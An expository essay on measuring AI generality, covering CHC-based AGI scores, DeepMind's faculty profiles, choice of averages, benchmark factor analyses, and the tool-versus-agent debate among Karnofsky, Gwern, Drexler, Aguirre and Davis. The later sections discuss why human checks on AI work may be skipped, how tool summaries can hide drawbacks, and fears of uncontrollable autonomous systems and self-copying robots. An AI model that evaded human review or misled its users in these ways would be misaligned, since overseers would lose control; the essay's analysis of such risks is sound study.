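Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on data from the genre, though his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used. Opus 5's overall score of 43.4 averages over both kinds of game, so it doesn't show that the model improved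 at one and got worse at the other.

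## Classifying systems by the profile of their abilities

An overall score can't show whether a system is fairly good at everything or excellent at some things and very bad at others. Psychologists who test people have the same problem, so they report a profile as well as a total. Modern IQ tests give separate scores for abilities such as vocabulary, memory and processing speed, and a large gap between two of them can be more informative than the total.

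Psychologists identify these abilities by factor analysis. They give many tests to many people and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists look for a few underlying quantities, or factors, that could explain this. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges the results in three layers, with a single general factor, g, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

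### Ten domains at ten per cent each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and use CHC theory to turn this into a score. Their 33 names include Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the theory, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they left out six physical or sensory abilities from McGrew's list of 16. That left ten domains, each worth 10 per cent:

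| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | facts about the world, including common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | everything from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and manipulating information in mind | 2 | 4 |
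| Long-term memory storage | keeping newly learned information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each domain's ten points among narrower abilities and give sample tasks for each. In reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what others know or believe) two each, and planning and adaptation one each. One theory-of-mind question is whether a shopper who picks up a can of Pringles is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy. The adaptation task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by an unstated rule and learn only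 whether each choice was right. GPT-5 got no points for adaptation and two of the four for induction.

Graders are not limited to the sample tasks and can use the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise them to rephrase questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals. This flexibility makes the score harder to game, but it also lets two careful graders arrive at different totals for the same model.

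GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, two of them unsurprising because the tested version could not process images or audio. GPT-5 scored zero only in long-term memory storage, where a sample task is to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. Both models also got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. For example, a grader can ask which strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, although he never fought there.

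A calculator would score at most one point on this scale, for fast arithmetic. Deep Blue and AlphaFold would score zero, the same as a system with no abilities, because neither chess nor protein structure prediction is on the list. The scale measures how much of an educated adult's range of abilities a system covers, so specialised skill needs a separate measure.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and neither total is a good guide to how Astra would score. Astra would probably earn the adaptation point that GPT-5 missed, since the ARC-AGI-3 games also require a player to work out unstated rules from feedback. Memory storage is harder to judge, because Astra's network doesn't change as it plays but a harness can save its notes. A grader would have to decide whether those notes count as Astra's memory, and as many as ten points could depend on that decision alone. *Definitional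 alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, lists the treatment of memory among the choices that CHC theory leaves open, along with how to adapt human tests to machines, weight the domains and combine the scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues would be reluctant to award a system points for memory when it relies on notes. They call it a "capability contortion" when a strength covers for a weakness, such as when a model is given a huge amount of text at once because it can't remember what it read last week. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated context. But a person who keeps a diary because of a poor memory may still be a reliable colleague, so whether to count the notes depends on whether the grader wants to measure memory itself or what the system can get done.

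The equal weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Planning and moving a pointer quickly each earn one point, though few people would consider them equally important to intelligence. A sample planning task is to fit three European cities into a 14-day trip around the available flights, while the sample pointer task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

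### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes a different list of ten faculties, drawing on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as mental testing. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once. Hendrycks and colleagues gave speed a tenth of the total score, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They want testers to report it separately.

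The protocol starts with a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that models can't have trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Testers then place the system on the human distribution for each faculty, with a margin of uncertainty. This gives ten percentiles, which are not combined into a total score.

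A system's percentile depends on which people it is compared with. The Levels of AGI grid compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues instead propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system could translate Finnish better than most of these adults without being very good at it, since most of them don't know any Finnish.

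Tools also complicate the protocol. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. But if the system can search the internet, a history quiz no longer tests its memory. Giving the human participants a search engine makes the comparison fairer but doesn't solve this problem.

The framework from Burnell and colleagues is so far only a plan for measuring systems like Astra. They illustrate their profiles with three hypothetical systems and don't score a real one. They think existing benchmarks are inadequate for measuring these profiles, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and are working with academics on new ones.

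One of the hypothetical systems scores above the human median on all ten faculties, a standard few people would meet. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only about one person in a thousand would meet it. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, one in eleven would. A system that met this standard would have fewer below-median scores than most people in the sample, even if it did not excel at anything.

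### How the choice of average changes the verdict

Suppose system A scores 50 out of 100 on all ten abilities, while system B scores 90 on five and 10 on the other five. The usual average, the arithmetic mean, is 50 for both systems. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, and the harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of 1/score. Low scores reduce these two means more than they reduce the arithmetic mean.

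| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 18 | 10 |

With a pass mark of 40, both systems pass on the arithmetic mean, but only A passes on the others.

All four columns come from one formula, which Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues:

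M<sub>p</sub> = [ (s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n ]<sup>1/p</sup>

Here the s's are the scores and n is how many there are. The exponent p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. It gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, the harmonic mean at p = −1, and the lowest score as p falls without limit. Fourati took GPT-5's total as 58, from an earlier version of the Hendrycks paper:

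| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Average for p from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

The 16 depends on how Fourati handled a zero. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so he substituted a tiny positive number. If he had used one a hundred times smaller, the 16 would have been about 10, with no change in GPT-5's abilities. A zero from Hendrycks and colleagues also means only that a model earned no points on their tasks, which is a weak reason to reduce its whole average to zero.

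Fourati recommends the figures in the last column. He points out that GPT-5's score of 24 is much closer than 58 to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10 and 18 per cent for two versions. I don't find this persuasive, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities. Opus 5 later scored 90 per cent on the same puzzles, which doesn't show that it was 90 per cent of the way to AGI.

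His simulation of a better memory is more useful. He raised GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 30 out of 100 and left the other scores unchanged. With the published scores, this raises the arithmetic mean only from 57 to 60, but the geometric mean from 0 to 54. A laboratory could therefore raise a system's arithmetic mean by working on whatever was easiest to improve, but to raise the geometric mean it would have to start with the system's weakest ability.

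The right average depends on what someone wants to know. Suppose A's and B's scores are their percentage chances of success at ten kinds of task. If a user sends tasks at random, the arithmetic mean is the right average, and both systems succeed half the time. If the user can choose which tasks to send, B is better, because it succeeds 90 per cent of the time on the five kinds it does well.

If a project needs all ten tasks to go right, its chance of success is the product of the ten tasks' chances, assuming they are independent. That chance is about 1 in 1,000 for A and 1 in 170,000 for B, and the geometric mean ranks them in the same order. If the scores are speeds, such as pages processed per hour, and a project has ten equally long parts, the harmonic mean gives the overall speed. B would average only 18 pages an hour, because it would spend most of its time on the parts it does slowly.

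The lowest score matters most for judging whether a system could take over everything a person does. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model with a total score of 90 per cent but no memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no formula can rank all intelligent systems on a single scale without being arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The number of possible goals and environments is vast, and there is no natural way to list or weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different result.

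Some researchers call the pattern of abilities typical of people "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make, sometimes within the same subject. If they are right, one foolish mistake doesn't show that a system lacks great general ability.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier gives it the wrong label. Critics have inferred that such classifiers never learned what the objects were. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the classifiers were responding consistently to image features that people can't see. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes these as proof that humans lack general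 intelligence.

Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that, at best, these scores indicate broader abilities only in humans, for whom psychologists designed the tests. A model may solve the puzzles without having the other abilities that usually accompany this skill in people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that isolated mistakes are weak evidence, but a pattern of mistakes can still be strong evidence. Optical illusions rarely interfere with anyone's work, whereas a system that went wrong whenever a question contained an irrelevant detail would get most real questions wrong, since most contain some. The lack of a perfect scale also doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

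Melanie Mitchell is more suspicious of AI's successes in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. She describes a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". Small kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. Every model they tested did substantially worse with such details added. The study shows that a good score on the original problems had overstated what those models could do, though it doesn't show that Astra would make the same mistake.

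Another of her examples is a neural network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because photographs of malignant lesions often included one.

Using a ruler in the image to classify a lesion should not count as strange intelligence, because the ruler is not part of the lesion. The features in Ilyas's experiments did belong to the images the classifiers had to label. A tester can tell an unfamiliar method from a false one by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as whether the ruler is present, and checking whether the system still gets the right answer.

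Mitchell also says that in people, "one kind of skill can often predict abilities at similar skills", but that this isn't true of AI. Comparisons between models suggest a rather different conclusion.

### Benchmarks that rise and fall together

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 15 benchmarks, every pair of which had at least five models in common. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

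Factor analyses of language models have found a single general factor that explains most of the variation in their scores. It explained 66 per cent in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), compared with the 40 to 50 per cent typical in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks, two of which were mathematics tests.

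A single general factor doesn't explain all the differences between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one component captured about half the variation in scores, and that Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on a second, much weaker component. Models that scored high on the second component were good at tasks such as operating a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The *ADELE technical blog* also notes that a 2023 study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), whereas Ilić and Gignac found one.

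These results are compatible with an uneven profile, because a correlation doesn't measure the gap between two sets of scores. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 in mathematics, and 30, 20 and 10 in spatial reasoning. The correlation is 1, yet every model is 60 points worse at spatial reasoning. A weakness that all models share may not show up at all. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, and if every model did, the scores would have no variation for a factor to explain.

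Mitchell's claim is therefore wrong if it means that a model's rank on one benchmark doesn't predict its rank on another. It may still be right about a model's answers to particular questions. Benchmark scores average over many questions, so a model can rank near the top in arithmetic and still get a problem wrong when it includes an irrelevant detail, such as some kiwis being small.

### Why the factor may not be like g

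Between the ages of five and fifteen, taller children tend to know more words and do harder arithmetic, mostly because they are older. A factor analysis of height, vocabulary and arithmetic would find a strong common factor, which would mostly be age. Psychologists reduce this problem by comparing people of similar ages, but studies of AI often mix old, small models with new, large ones. Epoch AI warns that this mixing raises the correlations in its data. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

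Ilić and Gignac thought the similarity of their tests might have inflated the general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* likewise treats its single factor partly as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. Ilić and Gignac also declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence, because they would expect AGI to show up in spatial as well as verbal tests.

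The choice of systems also affects the size of the common factor. These studies compare language models that companies want to sell for many purposes. Epoch AI, which combines benchmark scores into a single number called the Epoch Capabilities Index, cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its domain. If researchers added Deep Blue, AlphaFold and hundreds of other specialised systems to the sample, along with a benchmark for each speciality, much of the common factor would disappear.

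Even among similar models of the same age, a common factor could have more than one cause. Epoch's essay on Claudiness distinguishes a "deep" explanation from a "contingent" one. In the deep explanation, a single ability underlies many tasks, so improving it improves all of them. The contingent explanation is that the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same under both explanations. If the contingent one is right, the factor would reflect how much money and effort a company had spent, and every improvement would need its own investment.

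The essay treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. It suggests that a better test would be to find a benchmark for something unusual that no developer has worked on, and see whether scores on it still correlate with the general factor. But people outside the companies don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

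## Tools, agents and collections of narrow systems

A profile of a system's abilities doesn't show who decides what the system does. A tool answers or computes on request and leaves the choice of goals and actions to people. AlphaFold is a tool because it predicts the shape of whatever protein a biologist submits. An agent chooses and takes a series of actions toward a goal. A driverless car is an agent because it chooses thousands of actions on a single journey without a person approving each one.

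It is easy to assume that narrow systems are tools and general ones are agents. But the two distinctions are independent, and all four combinations exist:

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | a calculator, AlphaFold | a language model that only answers questions |
| Agent | Deep Blue, a driverless car | Astra when it carries out a long project |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an AI system's autonomy from A.0 to A.5 and grade its generality separately. They give Waymo's driverless cars A.4 for autonomy because they can do all the driving unsupervised in certain circumstances. ChatGPT-3.5 gets only A.2 because a person has to start each task and check the output, but it ranks higher than the cars on their generality scale.

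The same program can also belong in different rows of the table, depending on how people use it. On an analysis board, Stockfish lists the best moves with a score for each, and the player picks one. If someone connects it to a chess website, it plays the moves itself, but its chess is no better or worse.

### What AlphaFold does

AlphaFold shows how valuable a narrow tool can be. Its input is a string of letters, one for each amino acid in a protein's chain. The 2020 version, AlphaFold 2, first searches databases for similar sequences from other species and lines them up. If positions 30 and 112 tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one would often spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network combines many clues like this with patterns learned from measured structures. It returns coordinates for the protein's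 atoms and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

AlphaFold 2 became known for its results at CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Entrants predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. Laboratories have measured these shapes but not yet published them, so entrants can't look up the answers. The main score, GDT, is the average of the percentages of the protein chain predicted to within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its measured position (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Researchers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87 in the hardest category, for proteins unlike any with a known structure.

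Measuring a single protein's structure can take a laboratory months or years. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have published AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Its 2024 successor, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Boltz-2, an open model that researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, also estimates how tightly a candidate drug binds to its target.

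AlphaFold 2 leaves out much of what biologists want to know about a protein. It usually predicts one fixed shape, while many proteins switch between several. It doesn't show the steps by which a chain folds, and it often predicts nearly the same shape after a mutation that would stop the real protein from holding that shape. Biologists also have to work out which protein matters in a disease before they use AlphaFold 2, and what to do about it afterwards, because it can do neither.

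Giving AlphaFold more freedom to act wouldn't make it broader. A laboratory could connect it to a robot that chose a protein, ran an experiment and used the result to choose the next one. The combination would be an agent, but it would still work only on proteins.

### Six levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues added a scale of autonomy to their grid for depth and breadth. It describes how a person and an AI system divide the work, and the last column gives the capability that they think is likely to make each arrangement workable:

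| Level | Role of the AI | Who does what | Example | Likely capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | a person does everything | sketching with a pencil | none |
| 1 | Tool | a person controls the task and automates small parts of it | reading a sign with a translation app | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2 | Consultant | the AI does substantial work, but only on request | summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
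| 3 | Collaborator | both coordinate goals and tasks as equals | training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4 | Expert | the AI leads, and a person guides it or does subtasks | advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5 | Agent | the AI works with full autonomy | an autonomous personal assistant | Virtuoso AGI (since renamed Exceptional) or superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues give protein folding as an example of scientific discovery at Level 4. Level 2 better describes how most biologists use AlphaFold, since they choose the protein and interpret the result. "Tool" in the broader sense used here covers Levels 1 and 2.

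Their main claim is that autonomy is a choice about deployment. Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but designers and users don't have to use them. Even if a car could drive itself anywhere, a person might still drive it to learn, to take a test, for pleasure, or because a sensor had failed. Likewise, a company could build an AGI and let it only answer questions.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits DeepMind's grid with making clear that autonomy doesn't affect a system's capability rating. Autonomy does matter in other definitions, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". A system that could answer any question but never acted would not qualify as AGI under the charter, but it could be in the top row of DeepMind's grid.

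Capability and autonomy are still related. Morris and colleagues think that Levels 3 to 5 may work well only if a system has certain metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to ask a person for help. But people can give a system more autonomy than its abilities justify. A thermostat has hardly any abilities, yet it can safely run unattended for years because it can't do much damage. Leaving a language model unattended is riskier if it can delete files.

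### Karnofsky's case for tools

If autonomy is a choice, people could build very capable systems without it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for doing so in a 2012 post on LessWrong. He was reviewing the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, which expected AGI to be an agent that pursues a goal with superhuman ability. The institute therefore thought it crucial to work out how to give such an agent a goal compatible with human values. Karnofsky thought that even a very careful attempt would probably end in disaster, and that the institute had overlooked a safer design.

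Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores several routes for distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The software is much better at planning routes than he is, but it has no goal it could advance by tricking him.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and other good options, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the second step, they can write a tool instead of an agent. He thought they could do this with nearly all existing software, and he expected AGI to work the same way by default, though he was not highly confident of this.

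Some people objected that AGI would come from a program that rewrites itself, and that such a program would have to be an agent. Karnofsky replied that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a better tool. Others worried that a tool would take dangerous actions to collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more, which people could then approve.

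The third objection was that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. Karnofsky accepted that they might, but he doubted that anyone that reckless would slow down to use the institute's theory of safe goals. He therefore thought the appropriate response was security measures to stop them.

### Why Gwern expected agents to win

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen addressed the third objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay he has since updated. He argues that agents will displace tools because they are more useful and more intelligent.

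His economic argument is that people become the slowest part of the process. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the AI and one for a person who checks the result. Skipping the check would save only a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes about 1 hour and 5 minutes, nearly all of it checking. Skipping the check would then make the job about 12 times as fast, so a company with impatient customers would be very tempted to skip it.

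The check may also become less useful as AI improves. Gwern describes how this happened in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mainly chose between moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

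He also argues that the ability to act makes a system better at finding answers. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 1,024 temperature settings that melts a material. A researcher who must choose all the tests in advance needs 1,023 to be certain of the answer, but one who can choose each test after seeing the last result needs only ten, because each result rules out half of the remaining settings. An AI system can benefit in a similar way from choosing what to read, how long to think, or when to run a program.

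Gwern adds that an agent can do everything a tool does by answering the question and taking no other action. So the best agent should never be worse than the best tool, provided the agent can learn when not to act.

This argument is incomplete because it covers only how well the two systems perform, not what they cost or how much harm they could do. A biologist who wants to know one protein's shape gains nothing from a version of AlphaFold that can also order chemicals, and would have to worry about it ordering something harmful. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks there will always be pressure to use them.

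He also thinks human approval is a weaker safeguard for tools than Karnofsky supposed. A tool's summary can leave out the one drawback that matters, and people check a tool less carefully the more often it is right. Gwern considered some of the dangers of tools mostly theoretical until he saw GPT-3 play the part of an agent convincingly, though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

### What the spread of agents shows

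Companies have tried to build agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list some of the efforts from 2024: Salesforce wanted to deploy a billion agents by the end of 2025, Microsoft was adding them to its business software, and Anthropic had released a version of Claude that could look at a screen, move the cursor and click. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both released agents that edit software, run tests and try to fix whatever fails. By 2026, the ability to carry out long tasks was a standard selling point for leading models, including Astra.

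Making a language model into an agent turned out to be easy. A harness sends the model a goal and a list of permitted commands. The model outputs a command, and the harness runs it and includes the result in the next request. This continues until the model signals that it has finished. The model is still only producing text, as it does when it answers a question.

Karnofsky was therefore right that programmers can separate calculating from acting. But customers can restore the instruction to act after developers remove it, often with a short program. A company that sells a broad tool can't assume that everyone will use it only as a tool.

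The evidence is stronger for Gwern's prediction that people would want agents than for his prediction that agents would displace tools. He wrote that people want to arrive without having to drive, not to get good driving directions. Waymo's cars now provide that in several American cities, but many more people still get directions from a phone and drive themselves. The figure of a billion agents was a target, so it is weak evidence of how many anyone uses. Many users of programming agents still approve important changes, so their agents keep some of a tool's restrictions.

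His claim about intelligence has held up well. His list of actions includes deciding how much computation to spend on a question, and reasoning at length helped o1 and o3 on ARC-AGI-1. But a person can still use o1 by asking a question and reading the answer, so a model can benefit from making choices within its own computation without being allowed to act on the world.

### Drexler's collection of services

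Karnofsky imagined a single general tool. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that general capability could instead come from a growing collection of systems. He called these systems services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document, recognising an image or designing an aircraft part. He called the whole collection comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

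Like the forty-skill system, a fixed collection couldn't take on anything new. Drexler's solution is to include services that build new services. Suppose a hospital wants software to forecast demand for blood, and nothing suitable exists. One service interprets the request and prompts the hospital for clarification, another suggests a design, and others build, test and monitor the product. The hospital gets a new bounded service without any single service having to learn to do everything.

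Drexler expected this to happen through the gradual automation of AI research. If AI can take over more and more human tasks, it can also take over more of the tasks that make up AI research. Improvements would speed up the process that produces further improvements, but no single system would have to rewrite itself. In workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he summed up his view as "Automated service development is general intelligence".

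A service can have a narrow task but still draw on very broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation, which might benefit from deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology. A translation service could have all that knowledge and still only turn one text into another. It would be a tool by the distinction in Karnofsky's post, but its breadth would be hard to rate using the grids and grades.

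The obvious objection is that something has to coordinate these services. Given a request such as "find out why infections went up in our hospital", the coordinator has to divide it into tasks, choose a service for each and notice when the results conflict. That seems to need general intelligence. Nilsson likewise forecast general programs that use specialised ones as tools.

Drexler answers that coordination is also a service, and that several services can share the work. For example, the collection could represent tasks and services as points in a mathematical space, with similar ones close together. It would then send each request to the nearest service. If none was near enough, it would send the request to the services that build new ones. He also points out that large organisations already divide up work to do things that no individual could.

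This answer is convincing for requests that resemble a known task. A telephone exchange connects millions of calls, though no part of it understands what the callers say. The answer is less convincing for the hospital's request, because the difficulty is working out what the tasks are. The comparison with organisations doesn't settle this, because their members are people. A company may divide its work into narrow jobs, but the people who do them, from the receptionist to the manager who reorganises the company after a fire, are generally intelligent.

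Drexler's view allows for a coordinating service with very broad abilities. His more important claim is that this service needn't be an agent with open-ended goals of its own. It could complete a request, report the result and stop. Because he regards Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) as a form of general intelligence, his disagreement with people who expect a single AGI is mainly about who sets the goals and how engineers organise the system.

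Language models have since made the objection look stronger. In an agent like Astra, a single broad model usually plans the project and calls on a search engine, a calculator or other software where they help. That fits Drexler's idea of combining services, but most of the generality is in the coordinator. Current practice doesn't rule out that a collection of narrower services could do the same job.

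A collection that can build any new service is general in the sense that it can eventually do any task. But if it needs ten million examples to build each one, Chollet would give it a low score for intelligence. A person who joins a new firm can often do something useful on their first day. To match that speed, the collection would have to use what its existing services had learned, and adding more services would not be enough.

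In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo called Drexler's ideas important but was sceptical of many of his conclusions. One reason for doubt is that someone could connect the services into an agent and give it an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible. Drexler argues that such agents would offer no compelling advantage, since the services could already do the work. That may be true for the economy as a whole, but less so for a person who wants the money. Drexler also expects powerful services to exist before powerful agents do, and thinks people could use those services for defence.

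### Staying with tools by choice

Other writers think people should keep AI as a tool even if agents would be more useful. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He thinks this combination makes people so effective and would let machines replace them. In his view, people could not control a superhuman system of this kind. He argues that even one that did what its owners wanted could concentrate power in a few companies and disrupt most people's work.

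Aguirre wants governments to prevent such systems and encourage what he calls Tool AI, which could still speed up medicine and science. His use of "tool" is broader than Karnofsky's. A driverless car can qualify, even though it acts on its own, because it is narrow, and a highly capable question-answering system can qualify because people decide what to do with the answers. He wants people to learn how to control more autonomous systems before deciding whether to build them.

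Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reaches a similar conclusion for almost opposite reasons in *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He put the chance that autonomous AI would become one of humanity's major problems within 200 years below 1%, and he worried much more about malicious people. He thought it was fairly easy to design a machine that people can switch off, unless they had put it in charge of something like the power grid.

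Davis prefers tools partly for ethical reasons. If a machine were conscious, people would have to ask whether it was wrong to switch it off and what they owed it. He thinks researchers should avoid building any machine they have reason to suspect is conscious, so that people can go on using programs as they choose. He also opposes robots that can copy themselves cheaply, and compares them to the rabbits that overran Australia. Neither danger requires superhuman intelligence, and even a stupid robot could be a serious nuisance if it was cheap and copied itself quickly.

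The main objection to both proposals, made by Gwern, is that anyone who gives up agents will lose to competitors who don't. Aguirre describes companies racing to automate labour and countries afraid of falling behind in military technology, so he doesn't rely on voluntary restraint. He proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and strict liability for developers whose systems combine all three properties. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the computing limits through the supply chain.

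Whether this would work depends mostly on whether rival governments would agree to it and could check each other's compliance. Unlike a rule against agents, limits on computing power don't depend on what customers do with a model after they get it, but they are less precise. Astra needs the same training whether it answers questions or carries out projects, so a limit low enough to prevent the agent would also prevent the tool.

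## Whether human intelligence is the right standard

Most of the measures described so far compare machines with people, from the percentiles in DeepMind's grid to the action counts in ARC-AGI-3. Using people as the standard for general intelligence makes sense only if people are generally intelligent, and some AI researchers say they aren't.

### The case that people are specialists

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) asks readers to imagine trying an AI that a company has announced as human-level. They ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company replies that most people can't do these things either, so the AI is human-level as claimed.

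Yampolskiy counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. People don't meet this standard, because programs can recover a password from the sound of typing, or tell from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke, and he thinks no unaided person could learn to do either. He also quotes Chollet's example of finding a route through a set of points. People are good at finding a short route, but when they have to find the longest one, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point.

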